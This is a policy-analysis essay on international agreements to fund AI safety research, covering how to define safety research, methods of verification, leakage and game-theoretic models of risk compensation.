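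One company's case, known mainly through unnamed sources, can't show how states would behave. OpenAI made its promise to the public, not to a partner that had promised something in return, and it could close the team without a vote. As in the American experience with Mission Innovation, the people who wanted to fulfil the promise did not control the resources. The case is most relevant to governments that plan to meet a safety target through private companies, because it suggests they would need a right to see how those companies use their computers.

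### Failure by degrees

These cases don't show that either form of commitment reliably produces research. The EU and most members of Mission Innovation missed their spending targets, OpenAI reportedly missed its own, and ITER is far over budget decades after it was first planned. The promises also differ in size, purpose and legal force, so their form can explain only part of the results.

These cases suggest that the two forms of commitment fail differently. Governments that promise to double their research spending but raise it by only 27 per cent still pay for that much more research, but a reactor that is nine-tenths complete produces no fusion power. ITER's members therefore have strong reasons to keep paying, since any member that stopped would waste what all of them had already spent. However, a late component from one member can delay everyone else.

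A sectoral agreement on safety research could avoid much of this risk by dividing the work into parts that are useful on their own. Under Agreement B, a test for one dangerous ability would be useful even if the tests for four others came late. Research on hardware for verifying commitments is harder to divide, because a device with one serious weakness may give states no more confidence than no device.

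## Can anyone verify a promise to do safety research?

Mission Innovation's totals were open to dispute partly because each member chose what to count. To avoid the same problem with Agreement A's 10 per cent target, the parties would have to agree on what counts as safety research before anyone could check their accounts.

### The line between safety and capabilities

Safety research is hard to separate from other AI research because the same work can make a system both safer and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, adjusts a model to give answers that people prefer. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) lists it as a way to align AI systems with human values. But people also prefer competent answers, so RLHF makes a model easier to sell. A company could truthfully tell a treaty inspector that its RLHF team does safety research and investors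 that the same team improves the product.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace arguments of this kind with measurement. The title is their term for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and reasoning. From these they calculated a single capabilities score for each model, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then checked whether the models that ranked highest on this score also ranked highest on common safety tests. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −100 per cent that they were reversed.

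| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
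| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely tracked general ability and the computing power used in training. A developer could improve its results on these tests just by training a larger model.

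Two measures of the same property can give very different results. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy in language models, because it rewards correct answers as well as realistic confidence. A measure that rewards only realistic confidence had a correlation of 20.1 per cent.

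These results matter for judging whether research is additional, because a government that pays researchers to raise a score may achieve little if ordinary progress will raise it anyway. But the correlation would make a poor legal standard, because it applies to tests rather than research projects and can change as training methods change. Ren and colleagues also left out areas without well-established tests, including transparency, so their method could not determine whether a project on the inner workings of models counted as safety research.

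Later researchers have drawn the line by definition. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classifies general improvements in reliability separately from safety. It counts resistance to deliberately misleading inputs as safety in a language model but as reliability in a narrow image-recognition system. Training methods that protect privacy count as ethics, while attacks that extract private data from a language model count as safety. These rules are sensible, but other sensible rules would give different totals.

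The Singapore AI Safety Institute's list of research priorities could be a starting point for a shared definition of safety research, but it was meant to guide research, not to determine which spending counts towards a commitment. A government might count much of its ordinary cyber-defence spending as safety research under the list's heading on societal resilience.

### Estimates of safety's share

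Silva also provides the newest estimate of how much AI research is about safety. One language model sorted 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. A second then kept only the papers in which safety was a main goal. By this count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent).

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an online post, applies a similar method to three large machine-learning conferences. It finds that safety's share grew from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only two of the three. The two studies confirm each other less than they seem to, because they share many papers, use nearly the same categories and rely on language models from the same company. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reported a Georgetown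 University estimate of about 2 per cent for 2017–2022.

Such figures can change several times over depending on the definition of safety. Silva compared part of the sample with *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by Roytburg and Miller, whose definition also includes robustness and uncertainty. Under Silva's scheme, only 27.3 per cent of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety counted as safety, while 31 per cent fell under reliability and 32 per cent under general machine learning. Some of the general machine learning papers may have little to do with AI safety on any definition, since Silva found that they used the vocabulary of safety in another sense.

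Applying a single definition also takes judgement. In Silva's study, the second reading rejected 31 per cent of the papers that the first had classed as safety research. A language model from another company repeated the second reading on a sample of safety and ethics papers. It matched the original decision on whether to keep a paper 85 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Whether a party close to the 10 per cent threshold passes could therefore depend on who or what classifies its papers.

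Safety's share of papers may differ from its share of spending, because one paper may cost a thousand times as much as another. Counts of conference papers also leave out company reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* claims that leading companies rarely publish research that would improve their best models. If so, safety is a smaller part of their work than their publications suggest. The estimate that safety took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing is closer to what Agreement A would measure, but it covers only one company in one week.

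A total also doesn't show what kind of safety research is being done. In Silva's count, only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were about methods for controlling untrustworthy AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that, in their published work, AI companies concentrate on testing and alignment and give low priority to risks that appear after a system is in use.

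### Passing or failing by definition

Suppose a party has a $10 billion AI research budget. It spends $0.6 billion on work that nearly everyone would call safety research, such as tests for dangerous abilities. It spends another $0.8 billion on RLHF and general reliability, which count as safety research only under a broad definition.

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
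| Share of the budget | 6% | 14% |
| Result under Agreement A | Fails by $0.4 billion | Passes with $0.4 billion to spare |

The party would have to move $400 million into safety research under the narrow definition, but could cut $400 million and still comply under the broad one. Unless the agreement specifies which definition applies, an auditor could confirm every payment and still not know whether the party had kept its promise.

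The party could also pass by reporting a smaller total. If it reclassified $4 billion of its AI research as ordinary software development, its reported AI research budget would fall to $6 billion, and $0.6 billion would be 10 per cent of that. Agreement A therefore needs to define AI research as well as safety research.

### Budgets and staff records

The Frascati Manual, the OECD's guide to measuring research and development, is the natural starting point for checking public spending. It counts an activity as research and development only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and possible to transfer or reproduce. Statisticians can then sort the spending by field of science and by purpose, such as health or defence. Common rules like these allow Eurostat to compare research spending across the European Union. But the manual has no standard category for AI safety,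 and much of the work would be counted as computer science. The parties would have to add and define a category themselves.

The manual also excludes routine testing. Developing a test for a dangerous ability would normally count as research, but running it routinely on new models probably would not. Little of what a state spent on running tests might therefore count towards Agreement A, whereas Agreement B could require the tests directly.

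Budget records show that a government approved and spent money, and an auditor can trace a payment to the laboratory that received it. The records reveal much less about what the laboratory did with the money. Many governments already publish their research grants, so checking them exposes few secrets. Company and military budgets are more sensitive because a breakdown by project would show rivals what an organisation was working on. An independent auditor could examine the breakdown in private and publish only the percentage spent on safety research.

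Spending on computing power is also hard to account for, because many companies use their own machines. Suppose a company uses 100 million chip-hours for safety research. If each hour costs it $1 but customers would pay $3, it could report spending either $100 million or $300 million. The parties could prevent this by requiring companies to value computing power at the same price for safety research and all other research.

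Staff records are harder to inflate in this way because each person's working hours are limited. Under the Frascati Manual, two researchers who each spend half their time on a project count as one full-time researcher. But someone has to estimate how much time each researcher spends, and researchers whose work improves both safety and capabilities may not know how much of their time to count as safety research.

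Counting only the staff of specialist safety groups would miss much of the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found links to known safety organisations or funders in only about 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026, although it probably missed some links. A full staff list would cover more of the field, but rivals could use it to identify people to recruit or spy on.

### Computing logs

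A computing log records which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. If an agreement set its target in computing power, as the AI Futures Project proposes, logs would be the main evidence. Because a party could falsify its own logs, inspectors would need ways to confirm them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors re-run some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the confirmed jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a large secret job. Few such trusted computers exist, and Scher and Thiergart caution that most of the approaches in their report need years of development, though they say physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready.

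Inspectors can expose false claims by re-running a small sample of reported experiments. Suppose a company lists 1,000 safety experiments, of which 100 never took place. If inspectors choose 20 at random, they have about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of picking at least one of the false ones.

RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six sources of evidence, three that rely on technology and three that rely on people. It draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research.

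| Source of evidence | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace old chips |
| Devices on the network | They compare data passing between chips with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | They show whether the declared jobs explain the power used | Inspectors need separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
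| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Other states find it hard to check |

RAND's researchers think states could eventually combine these methods into a reliable system, but they expect that a determined state could get around the first three until the technology improves. The report covers the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months, so its methods suit major training runs better than small research projects.

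The technical methods could show which model, data and code a party used, but not why. A small training run that tests a way of detecting deception may look exactly like one that tests a way of writing better software. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to read the research plan and probably the code. Re-running a job could also expose the model and its training data. Power readings expose much less, but they also reveal little about a job's purpose.

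### Auditors, insiders and advance plans

Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests placing auditors inside AI organisations in the same way, to check that they are not doing forbidden research. The same auditors could also check on promised research by seeing whether a safety team had received its staff and chips. Outsiders could learn this about OpenAI's Superalignment team only from unnamed sources.

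Resident auditors would also see more secrets, including unreleased models and business plans, than any other kind of inspector. A state might refuse auditors from a rival but accept them from a neutral country. Scher discusses having organisations keep records of meetings, code and computing jobs and hand over selected ones on request, which would be easier to accept but would provide weaker evidence. Another option is to have an AI system read the code and report only whether it breaks a rule, though inspectors would need to trust that system.

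Employees can provide evidence too. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the government collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar programme might work better for promised research than for forbidden research, because scientists whose promised chips never arrive have a reason to complain, while people who join a secret project have usually agreed to keep it secret.

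Registering research plans in advance could also help. Scher proposes it mainly to stop organisations from starting forbidden research by accident. For promised research, it would make it harder to relabel an old project as a new safety programme. A team that found nothing could also show that it had followed its plan, which would help to distinguish failure from neglect. Plans reveal an organisation's research ideas, so inspectors might have to keep them confidential until the work was finished.

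### Published results and replication

Publication is the least intrusive evidence, because the party decides what to disclose. A published result shows that some work took place and lets other scientists judge its quality, but it doesn't show how much the work cost, when it began or whether the party would have done it anyway. Some results are also too dangerous to publish in full, such as those of a test that reveals how a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

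A company's publications are a poor measure of its total research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders therefore can't tell what fraction of a company's research its safety papers represent.

Replication, in which a second team repeats the work, provides stronger evidence. The other parties can run a new safety test on their own models and see whether it works. This lets the parties to Agreement B partly check each other's compliance, because a state that receives a useless test will soon find out. Repeating a study of an unreleased model is harder, since the second team needs access to that model.

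Scher and Thiergart describe a possible solution in which both sides approve the test code and run it in a protected part of a chip, where neither can see the other's secrets. The two sides would also have to confirm that the model tested was the one in use. Existing chips may not be secure against a determined state, and researchers still don't know how to test for many important properties.

There is little evidence so far on how well safety research would stand up to such checks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a plan to examine at least 30 papers for five signs of good research practice. Its pilot covers ten papers, which is too few to judge the field, and one researcher assessed them all.

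### Promised research and forbidden research

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements aim to prove that something did not happen. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing limits on AI research. Eight would help uncover secret projects, twelve would monitor organisations that had declared themselves, five would check the use of declared chips, and three would stop dangerous models, methods or data from spreading. Five of the 28, such as training researchers in the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easy verification would be overall.

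Small experiments are especially hard to find. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements in training methods that developers had used in the leading open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more computing capacity than eight H100s, which are advanced Nvidia AI chips. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

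Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and the private research of companies such as OpenAI, so the programmes behind these improvements probably used more computing power. Among innovations that needed significant computing, total use also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, which would be easier to detect. Some ideas also have to be tested at a large scale before anyone knows whether they work.

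A promise to do research is easier to verify than a ban on research, because a state that has done the work wants others to see it instead of wanting to hide it. The state has to show inspectors evidence of the work to get credit for it, so they don't need to search every building in the country.

Agreement A is a partial exception because it sets safety spending as a share of all AI research. In the $10 billion example, hiding $4 billion of capabilities research would raise the safety share just as effectively as reclassifying it. Inspectors would therefore have to look for undeclared research, but they could ignore the smallest projects, because the small experiments that could defeat a ban would hardly affect a spending share. A machine with eight H100 chips costs well under $1 million, which is less than 0.01 per cent of the $10 billion budget.

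Agreement B can have a similar problem if it promises complete coverage. A government can easily prove that it analysed ten incidents, but it can't easily prove that there was no eleventh. Negotiators could ask governments to analyse every incident on a shared public list, although a government could still try to keep an embarrassing case off the list.

Verifying promised research also requires judging its quality, which an inspector looking for banned experiments doesn't have to do. Under Agreement B, somebody has to decide whether a test is useful or just good enough to satisfy the wording. Experts may disagree about that even when they have seen all the evidence.

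### When AI systems do the research

The value of each kind of evidence will change if AI systems take over more of the research. A staff list would reveal little about a laboratory where 20 people supervised thousands of AI agents. Paper counts would also become less useful if an agent could write hundreds of papers cheaply.

Computing logs would become more important because they can record an AI agent's instructions, code and written reasoning. Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to watching AI systems closely than to watching people. Inspectors could use another AI system to sort these records into safety and capabilities research. But an organisation might disguise its work to fool that system, and the two kinds of research would still be as hard to tell apart.

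The line between safety research and capabilities research could become even harder to draw. Suppose a company builds an AI agent that designs and runs safety experiments. With small changes, the same agent could run experiments to improve capabilities. The company might count the whole cost of building the agent as safety research and then use it mostly for something else. An agreement could instead count only the computing power the agent uses on approved safety projects.

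An AI agent might also repeat in hours an experiment that would take a person weeks. The parties would need the system that checks the work to be somewhat independent of the one that did it, because two systems using the same model might make the same mistakes.

Secret research would be harder to detect, since AI models are easy to copy and small ones can run on ordinary computers. This is a serious problem for a ban, but it matters less for a promise to do research, because a state gets no credit for work it keeps hidden.

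### Are sectoral commitments always easier to verify?

Sectoral commitments may be easier to verify, depending on the details of the two agreements, because inspectors know what to look for. Under Agreement B, they can ask for a particular test and try it, whereas under Agreement A they need to examine a party's whole AI research budget and settle many disputes about definitions.

Suppose a government promises to spend at least $200 million a year on public grants for AI safety research. This is an aggregate target, since the government can choose which areas of safety research to fund. It publishes every grant, and the universities that receive the money confirm the payments. Other states may object that some projects aren't really about safety, but they can identify those projects from the published grants.

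Another government might make a sectoral promise to study whether its unreleased military AI models can hide their abilities from testers. The subject is precise, but to verify the research, foreign inspectors would need access to some of the state's most closely guarded systems. If the government refused access, they would have to rely on its word. An aggregate commitment would be much easier to verify in this case.

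A sectoral promise of money also raises the question of which work counts toward it. A government that promised $60 million for model evaluations would have to decide whether to count a test of how well a model finds software flaws, since developers could use the result to prevent attacks or to advertise a security product. Joint research on verification could reduce the secrets at risk in such cases, but governments would still have to decide which work to count.

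For Agreements A and B as they stand, the main differences are these.

| | Agreement A: 10 per cent of AI research spending | Agreement B: specified work in three areas |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors must see | Total AI research spending and the part that goes to safety, under shared definitions | The tests, incident analyses and verification technology, with enough access to try them |
| Who could check | National audit offices for public money, and independent auditors with access to company accounts and computing logs | Experts from other parties, who could run the tests on their own models, and a joint technical body for sensitive work |
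| Secrets at risk | The size and direction of all AI research, including commercial and military programmes | Details of particular models, incidents and security weaknesses |
| What remains uncertain | Whether disputed projects count, whether the total leaves out hidden research, and whether the spending is additional or useful | Whether the work is good enough, whether incidents are missing, and whether the party would have done the work anyway |

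## Where can the effect of a commitment leak away?

A state could verifiably do all the safety research it promised without increasing the world's total. It might close one safety programme to pay for another, or another state might cut its own safety spending in response. Both are forms of leakage, a problem climate economists have studied closely.

### How limits leak

The leakage rate of a restriction is the increase it causes outside the area it covers, divided by the reduction inside that area. If the parties to a climate treaty cut their emissions by 100 units and this causes emissions elsewhere to rise by 30, the leakage rate is 30 per cent and world emissions fall by 70. At a rate of 100 per cent, world emissions stay the same, and above that they rise.

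Pirlot (2024), in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*, describes two main channels of carbon leakage. The first is competition between producers. Climate rules raise costs for factories at home, so companies move to countries with weaker rules, or companies already there produce more. The second is the price of fuel. When the parties burn less coal and oil, world prices fall and other countries burn more. This extra demand pushes prices up again, which partly offsets the leakage. Governments mostly try to prevent only the first kind, for example by giving exposed industries free emission permits or charging for the carbon in imports.

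In most of economists' simulations of climate policy, the leakage rate is between about 5 and 30 per cent. The estimate that Kyoto left carbon footprints unchanged implies a rate close to 100 per cent. The results depend partly on which countries and industries a policy covers.

Pirlot points out that leakage would not harm the climate under a binding ceiling on world emissions, because a factory's emissions would still count towards the ceiling if it moved abroad. Neither Kyoto nor the Paris Agreement sets such a ceiling. A limit on a country's total emissions does, however, cover leakage between sectors within that country. If a country limits emissions only from power stations, electricity becomes more expensive and households may burn more gas for heating. A limit on total emissions would also cover the emissions from that gas.

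### Why promised research behaves differently

Promised research can help countries outside the agreement. When a party publishes a good safety test, a regulator in a non-party can use it too, so the effect abroad adds to the effect at home instead of cancelling it. This free riding may discourage others from joining, but it doesn't make the research less useful.

Non-parties might cut their own research because they can rely on the parties' results. If the parties add 100 units of research and non-parties cut 30, the world gains only 70. This loss can't be large while most non-parties spend little on safety research.

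The larger losses probably happen inside the parties. Suppose a state reports spending 100 units of money on new safety research, but an auditor finds that 40 went to relabelled older work and another 20 came from a different safety programme.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reported new safety research | 100 |
| Relabelled work | −40 |
| Money taken from other safety research | −20 |
| Additional research | 40 |

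Even the last 40 is additional only if the state would not have spent it without the agreement.

Part of the 40 could also come at the expense of other countries. If the state spends 10 of it hiring people away from similar safety work in a non-party, and their old employer can't replace them, the world gains only 30. This loss doesn't occur if the employer trains replacements or if the recruits come from capabilities research. If all the parties start hiring at once, they may also bid up salaries. With salaries 25 per cent higher, 40 pays for only as much work as 32 did before.

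### Which form loses more?

An aggregate target encourages relabelling, because every project that a state can count as safety research brings it closer to the target. It also encourages states to choose cheap topics, or ones they wanted to fund anyway. A company with a spending quota would pick the safety work that most improved its products.

A state can often meet a sectoral commitment by moving money from other areas of safety research, but it can't meet an aggregate target that way. For example, a state might spend $40 million on model evaluations and $60 million on other safety research. If it promises to spend $60 million on evaluations, it can move $20 million from the other research and keep its promise without funding any additional research. If it promises to raise its total from $100 million to $120 million, the same move leaves it $20 million short.

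Promising results instead of money doesn't fully prevent this. Under Agreement B, a government could deliver its tests on time by reassigning the scientists who had been studying how models work inside. Other parties would see the new tests but might not notice for years that the government had abandoned the earlier research.

Research on education and health shows that governments often use earmarked money to replace their own. In 2004 the economist Nora Gordon found that Title I, a federal grant for American schools with many poor pupils, raised school spending at first, but that within three years local governments had cut their own contributions enough to offset much of the increase. In 2010 Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated that governments in developing countries cut their own health spending by $0.43 to $1.14 for every dollar of health aid they received. But when Rajaie Batniji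 and Eran Bendavid reanalysed the data in 2012, they no longer found a clear effect after excluding questionable figures.

Both examples concern money from outside, whereas parties to a safety agreement would mostly spend their own. But a finance ministry can face a similar temptation to use promised research as a reason to cut research that nobody promised. Gordon's result also suggests that a review after one year would be too early to show whether the commitment had really added research.

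### When safety results make AI more capable

Research can be additional and still do less good than its funders hoped if it also helps developers build more powerful systems. Publishing the results then helps non-parties do the same. Blomquist and colleagues see a conflict between sharing advances in safety and limiting the spread of capabilities with military uses.

How much this matters depends on how heavily a country that is behind relies on the leader's ideas. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival AI powers, one six months behind the other. The follower gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, or about 15 months if ideas spread half as fast. Gan calculated the 81 per cent from assumptions about the size of the lead and the time needed to catch up,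 rather than measuring it.

The parties could reduce this loss by publishing tests and incident analyses while restricting training methods that improve both safety and performance. A sectoral agreement can specify that distinction in its text, whereas under an aggregate target each government would decide for itself what to publish and what to restrict.

### Can safety research make AI development more dangerous?

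Even research with no direct effect on capabilities could increase danger if it made states willing to take risks they had previously refused. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster and lose some or all of the added safety.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, shows how this could happen between states. In its model, two rivals compete to be the first to deploy a technology successfully. Each has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3, which rises by chance over time. In every round a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version offers a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster, which would also hurt the rival. At level 3 the technology is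 completely safe.

A state receives 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster and −*e* if its rival wins. The number *e*, called enmity in the model, lies between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. The states' behaviour depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time it is deployed.

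| Chance of disaster from the most powerful version | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait at first, and use the weaker version if the state behind catches up |
| About 17% to 20% | The state behind waits, and both use the powerful version if it catches up |
| Below about 17% | Both always use the most powerful version they can build |

Suppose safety research reduces that chance from 21 to 16 per cent. The technology is safer, but both states switch from the most cautious behaviour in the table to the least cautious, so the overall chance of disaster rises. Below about 17 per cent, every further improvement in safety lowers the overall chance of disaster, because the states can't become any more reckless.

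Stafford and colleagues prove the result for rivals with equal knowledge, provided that the weaker version carries a low risk of disaster and has a moderate chance of success. Their calculations suggest that it also holds when one rival is ahead. According to the public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety research only when rivals are not already deploying the riskiest technologies.

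In the model, higher enmity makes states more willing to use powerful AI systems. Bitter rivals may therefore already be deploying them, so research that makes these systems safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk. Safety research is most likely to backfire between states on fairly good terms, because it may encourage them to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. These states are also the most likely to sign an agreement on safety research.

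The draft suggests two ways to avoid the problem. Scientists could sometimes wait to share their results until they could make a powerful technology much safer, not just slightly safer. They could also make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it instead. Negotiators could write work on the less powerful version into a sectoral commitment, but an aggregate target would not ensure that anyone did this work.

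### A model with a different answer

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about some kinds of safety research. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI, and a safe limit on capability rises steadily as safety research advances. A disaster that ends both companies' profits is possible only if either company exceeds the limit. The economists think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

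The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as the safe limit does. In the simplest version, the danger beyond the limit is a constant rate, λ. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Pacing can last if λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), and constant racing can last if λ is no more than (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2 and β = 1, pacing can last if λ is at least 1 − *g*, and constant racing can last if λ is no more than 2(1 − *g*).

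| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Danger beyond the limit (λ) | Pacing needs λ of at least | Racing needs λ of at most | Which can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Racing |

In the first three rows, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because a company that keeps to the safe limit gives up less growth. In the last row, safety progress is as fast as in the second, but the danger is half as great and pacing can no longer last.

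The two models therefore disagree less than they seem to. In both, making a reckless choice less deadly can encourage recklessness. Fudenberg and Koh add that raising the level at which AI is safe encourages restraint. Better methods for proving that a system is safe might raise that level, while emergency measures for containing a system that has gone wrong might only make recklessness less deadly. Real projects may do both. But racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities, if the danger grows gradually from zero as companies pass the safe limit.

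Both models treat the progress of safety as given, so they do not show how much safety research states or companies would choose to fund. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough idea of what compulsory safety research might achieve. Its model has three competing companies and assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if they race. Requiring each company to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety lowers that chance to 53.6 per cent. If the companies coordinated their speed, it would be 4.1 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

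### When limits on development help non-parties

Limits on AI development can leak in much the same way as limits on emissions. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will send AI development to places with little oversight. The paper disputes this argument and calls the idea of a Chinese "wild west" largely a myth. OpenAI also has an interest in lighter regulation, which is a reason to treat its warning with care.

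Few countries could host a large AI project. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a count of public cloud services in which only 30 countries had the specialised chips that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with these chips, and all other countries together had 52. The count leaves out private data centres, but it suggests that an agreement between a few states could cover most of the places leading developers might move to. If either China or the United States stayed out, much of the work restricted elsewhere could move there.

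A limit can also fail without any company moving abroad, if a rival keeps advancing while the restrained country slows down. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tests a domestic rule that slows development whenever the danger reaches a ceiling. For the leading country considered alone, the rule reduces the chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. But with a rival racing, the chance that either country causes one rises from 80 to 97 per cent. The rule slows the leader late, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up and build equally dangerous systems.

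Another domestic rule does much better in the same model. If the leader uses 5 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research and 25 per cent for safety throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls to 41 per cent, even if the rival races. This rule spreads the delay over the whole period. The comparison depends on assumed numbers and on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final stage of development.

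Falling behind may also make people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race tended to choose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponents' earlier actions. Governments may react similarly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may face a harder choice between safety and capabilities if they believe others are not taking comparable measures.

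A promise to do research carries less of this risk, because a state can keep it without slowing its AI development. Agreement A is a partial exception, because cutting other AI research also raises safety's share. A company that spends $150 million of its $2 billion research budget on safety could raise that share to 10 per cent at home by moving $500 million of capabilities research to a non-party. The amounts of safety and capabilities research worldwide would not change. The parties could prevent this by counting a company's research worldwide.

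### Baselines and maintenance of effort

A baseline is the level of spending from which the parties measure an increase. The parties should base it on spending from before negotiations began, or some states will cut their spending just before they sign to lower the baseline. Averaging over several years would also prevent one unusually low year from making later increases look impressive.

Past spending is a poor baseline in a fast-growing field. If a state's safety spending is 100 and already growing by 50 per cent a year, it will reach 225 in two years without an agreement, so a promise to double it in that time would require nothing extra. The parties could compare spending with a forecast instead, but each state would then want a low forecast. A target expressed as a share of AI research avoids part of the problem, because the required amount rises as the field grows.

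A maintenance-of-effort rule requires a state to keep up its existing spending when it adds the promised work. In the earlier example of 100 in reported research, such a rule could recover the 20 that came from another safety programme. It would not detect the 40 of relabelled work, which the parties could find only with a shared definition and old project records.

The details of the rule matter. Title I already had a rule that generally required school districts to keep spending at 90 per cent or more of its earlier level, but much of the federal money still replaced local money. If a rule allowed a 10 per cent cut every year, spending could fall to 73 per cent of its original level after three years.

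For Agreement B, a maintenance-of-effort rule would have to cover safety research outside the three listed areas, so inspectors would need to see the whole safety budget and decide what belonged in it. The sectoral agreement would then be less of an improvement in verification. Inspectors would still only have to check that spending had not fallen, and would not need to measure AI research as a whole.

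### Wider membership and conditional access

Wider membership reduces leakage to non-parties. If two countries both belong and report their research together, a scientist's move from one to the other shows up as a loss for the first as well as a gain for the second. For limits on development, getting the few countries that can host large AI projects to join matters far more than the total number of members.

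Members can also strengthen a limit by promising research alongside it. In Gan's model, two countries that pause AI development have less and less time to respond to cheating, because the computing power available for a secret project keeps growing. Under the paper's main assumptions, the pause remains worth keeping for 18.9 months. If both countries also do the same verified safety research, it remains worth keeping for 25.5 months. The research makes the pause safer, so each country gains more from continuing it and less from cheating.

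To attract members, the parties could share some results only with states that join. This would give states a reason to contribute, but it would sacrifice the main advantage of promised research, that it can make AI safer everywhere. The parties would lose less by withholding results that also make AI more capable, which may be the ones non-parties most want.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a more direct exchange, in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself in some circumstances, because each side receives something the other could stop providing. For AI, the leader would have to find discoveries that are valuable to its rival but not dangerous in the rival's hands.

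Governments could also put conditions on access to computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments allow companies to acquire very large numbers of advanced chips only if the companies accept oversight. If the countries that supply the chips applied the same condition to exports, a company could not escape a limit simply by moving to a country outside the agreement. The condition would have less effect on a country that could make its own chips or had already stockpiled them.

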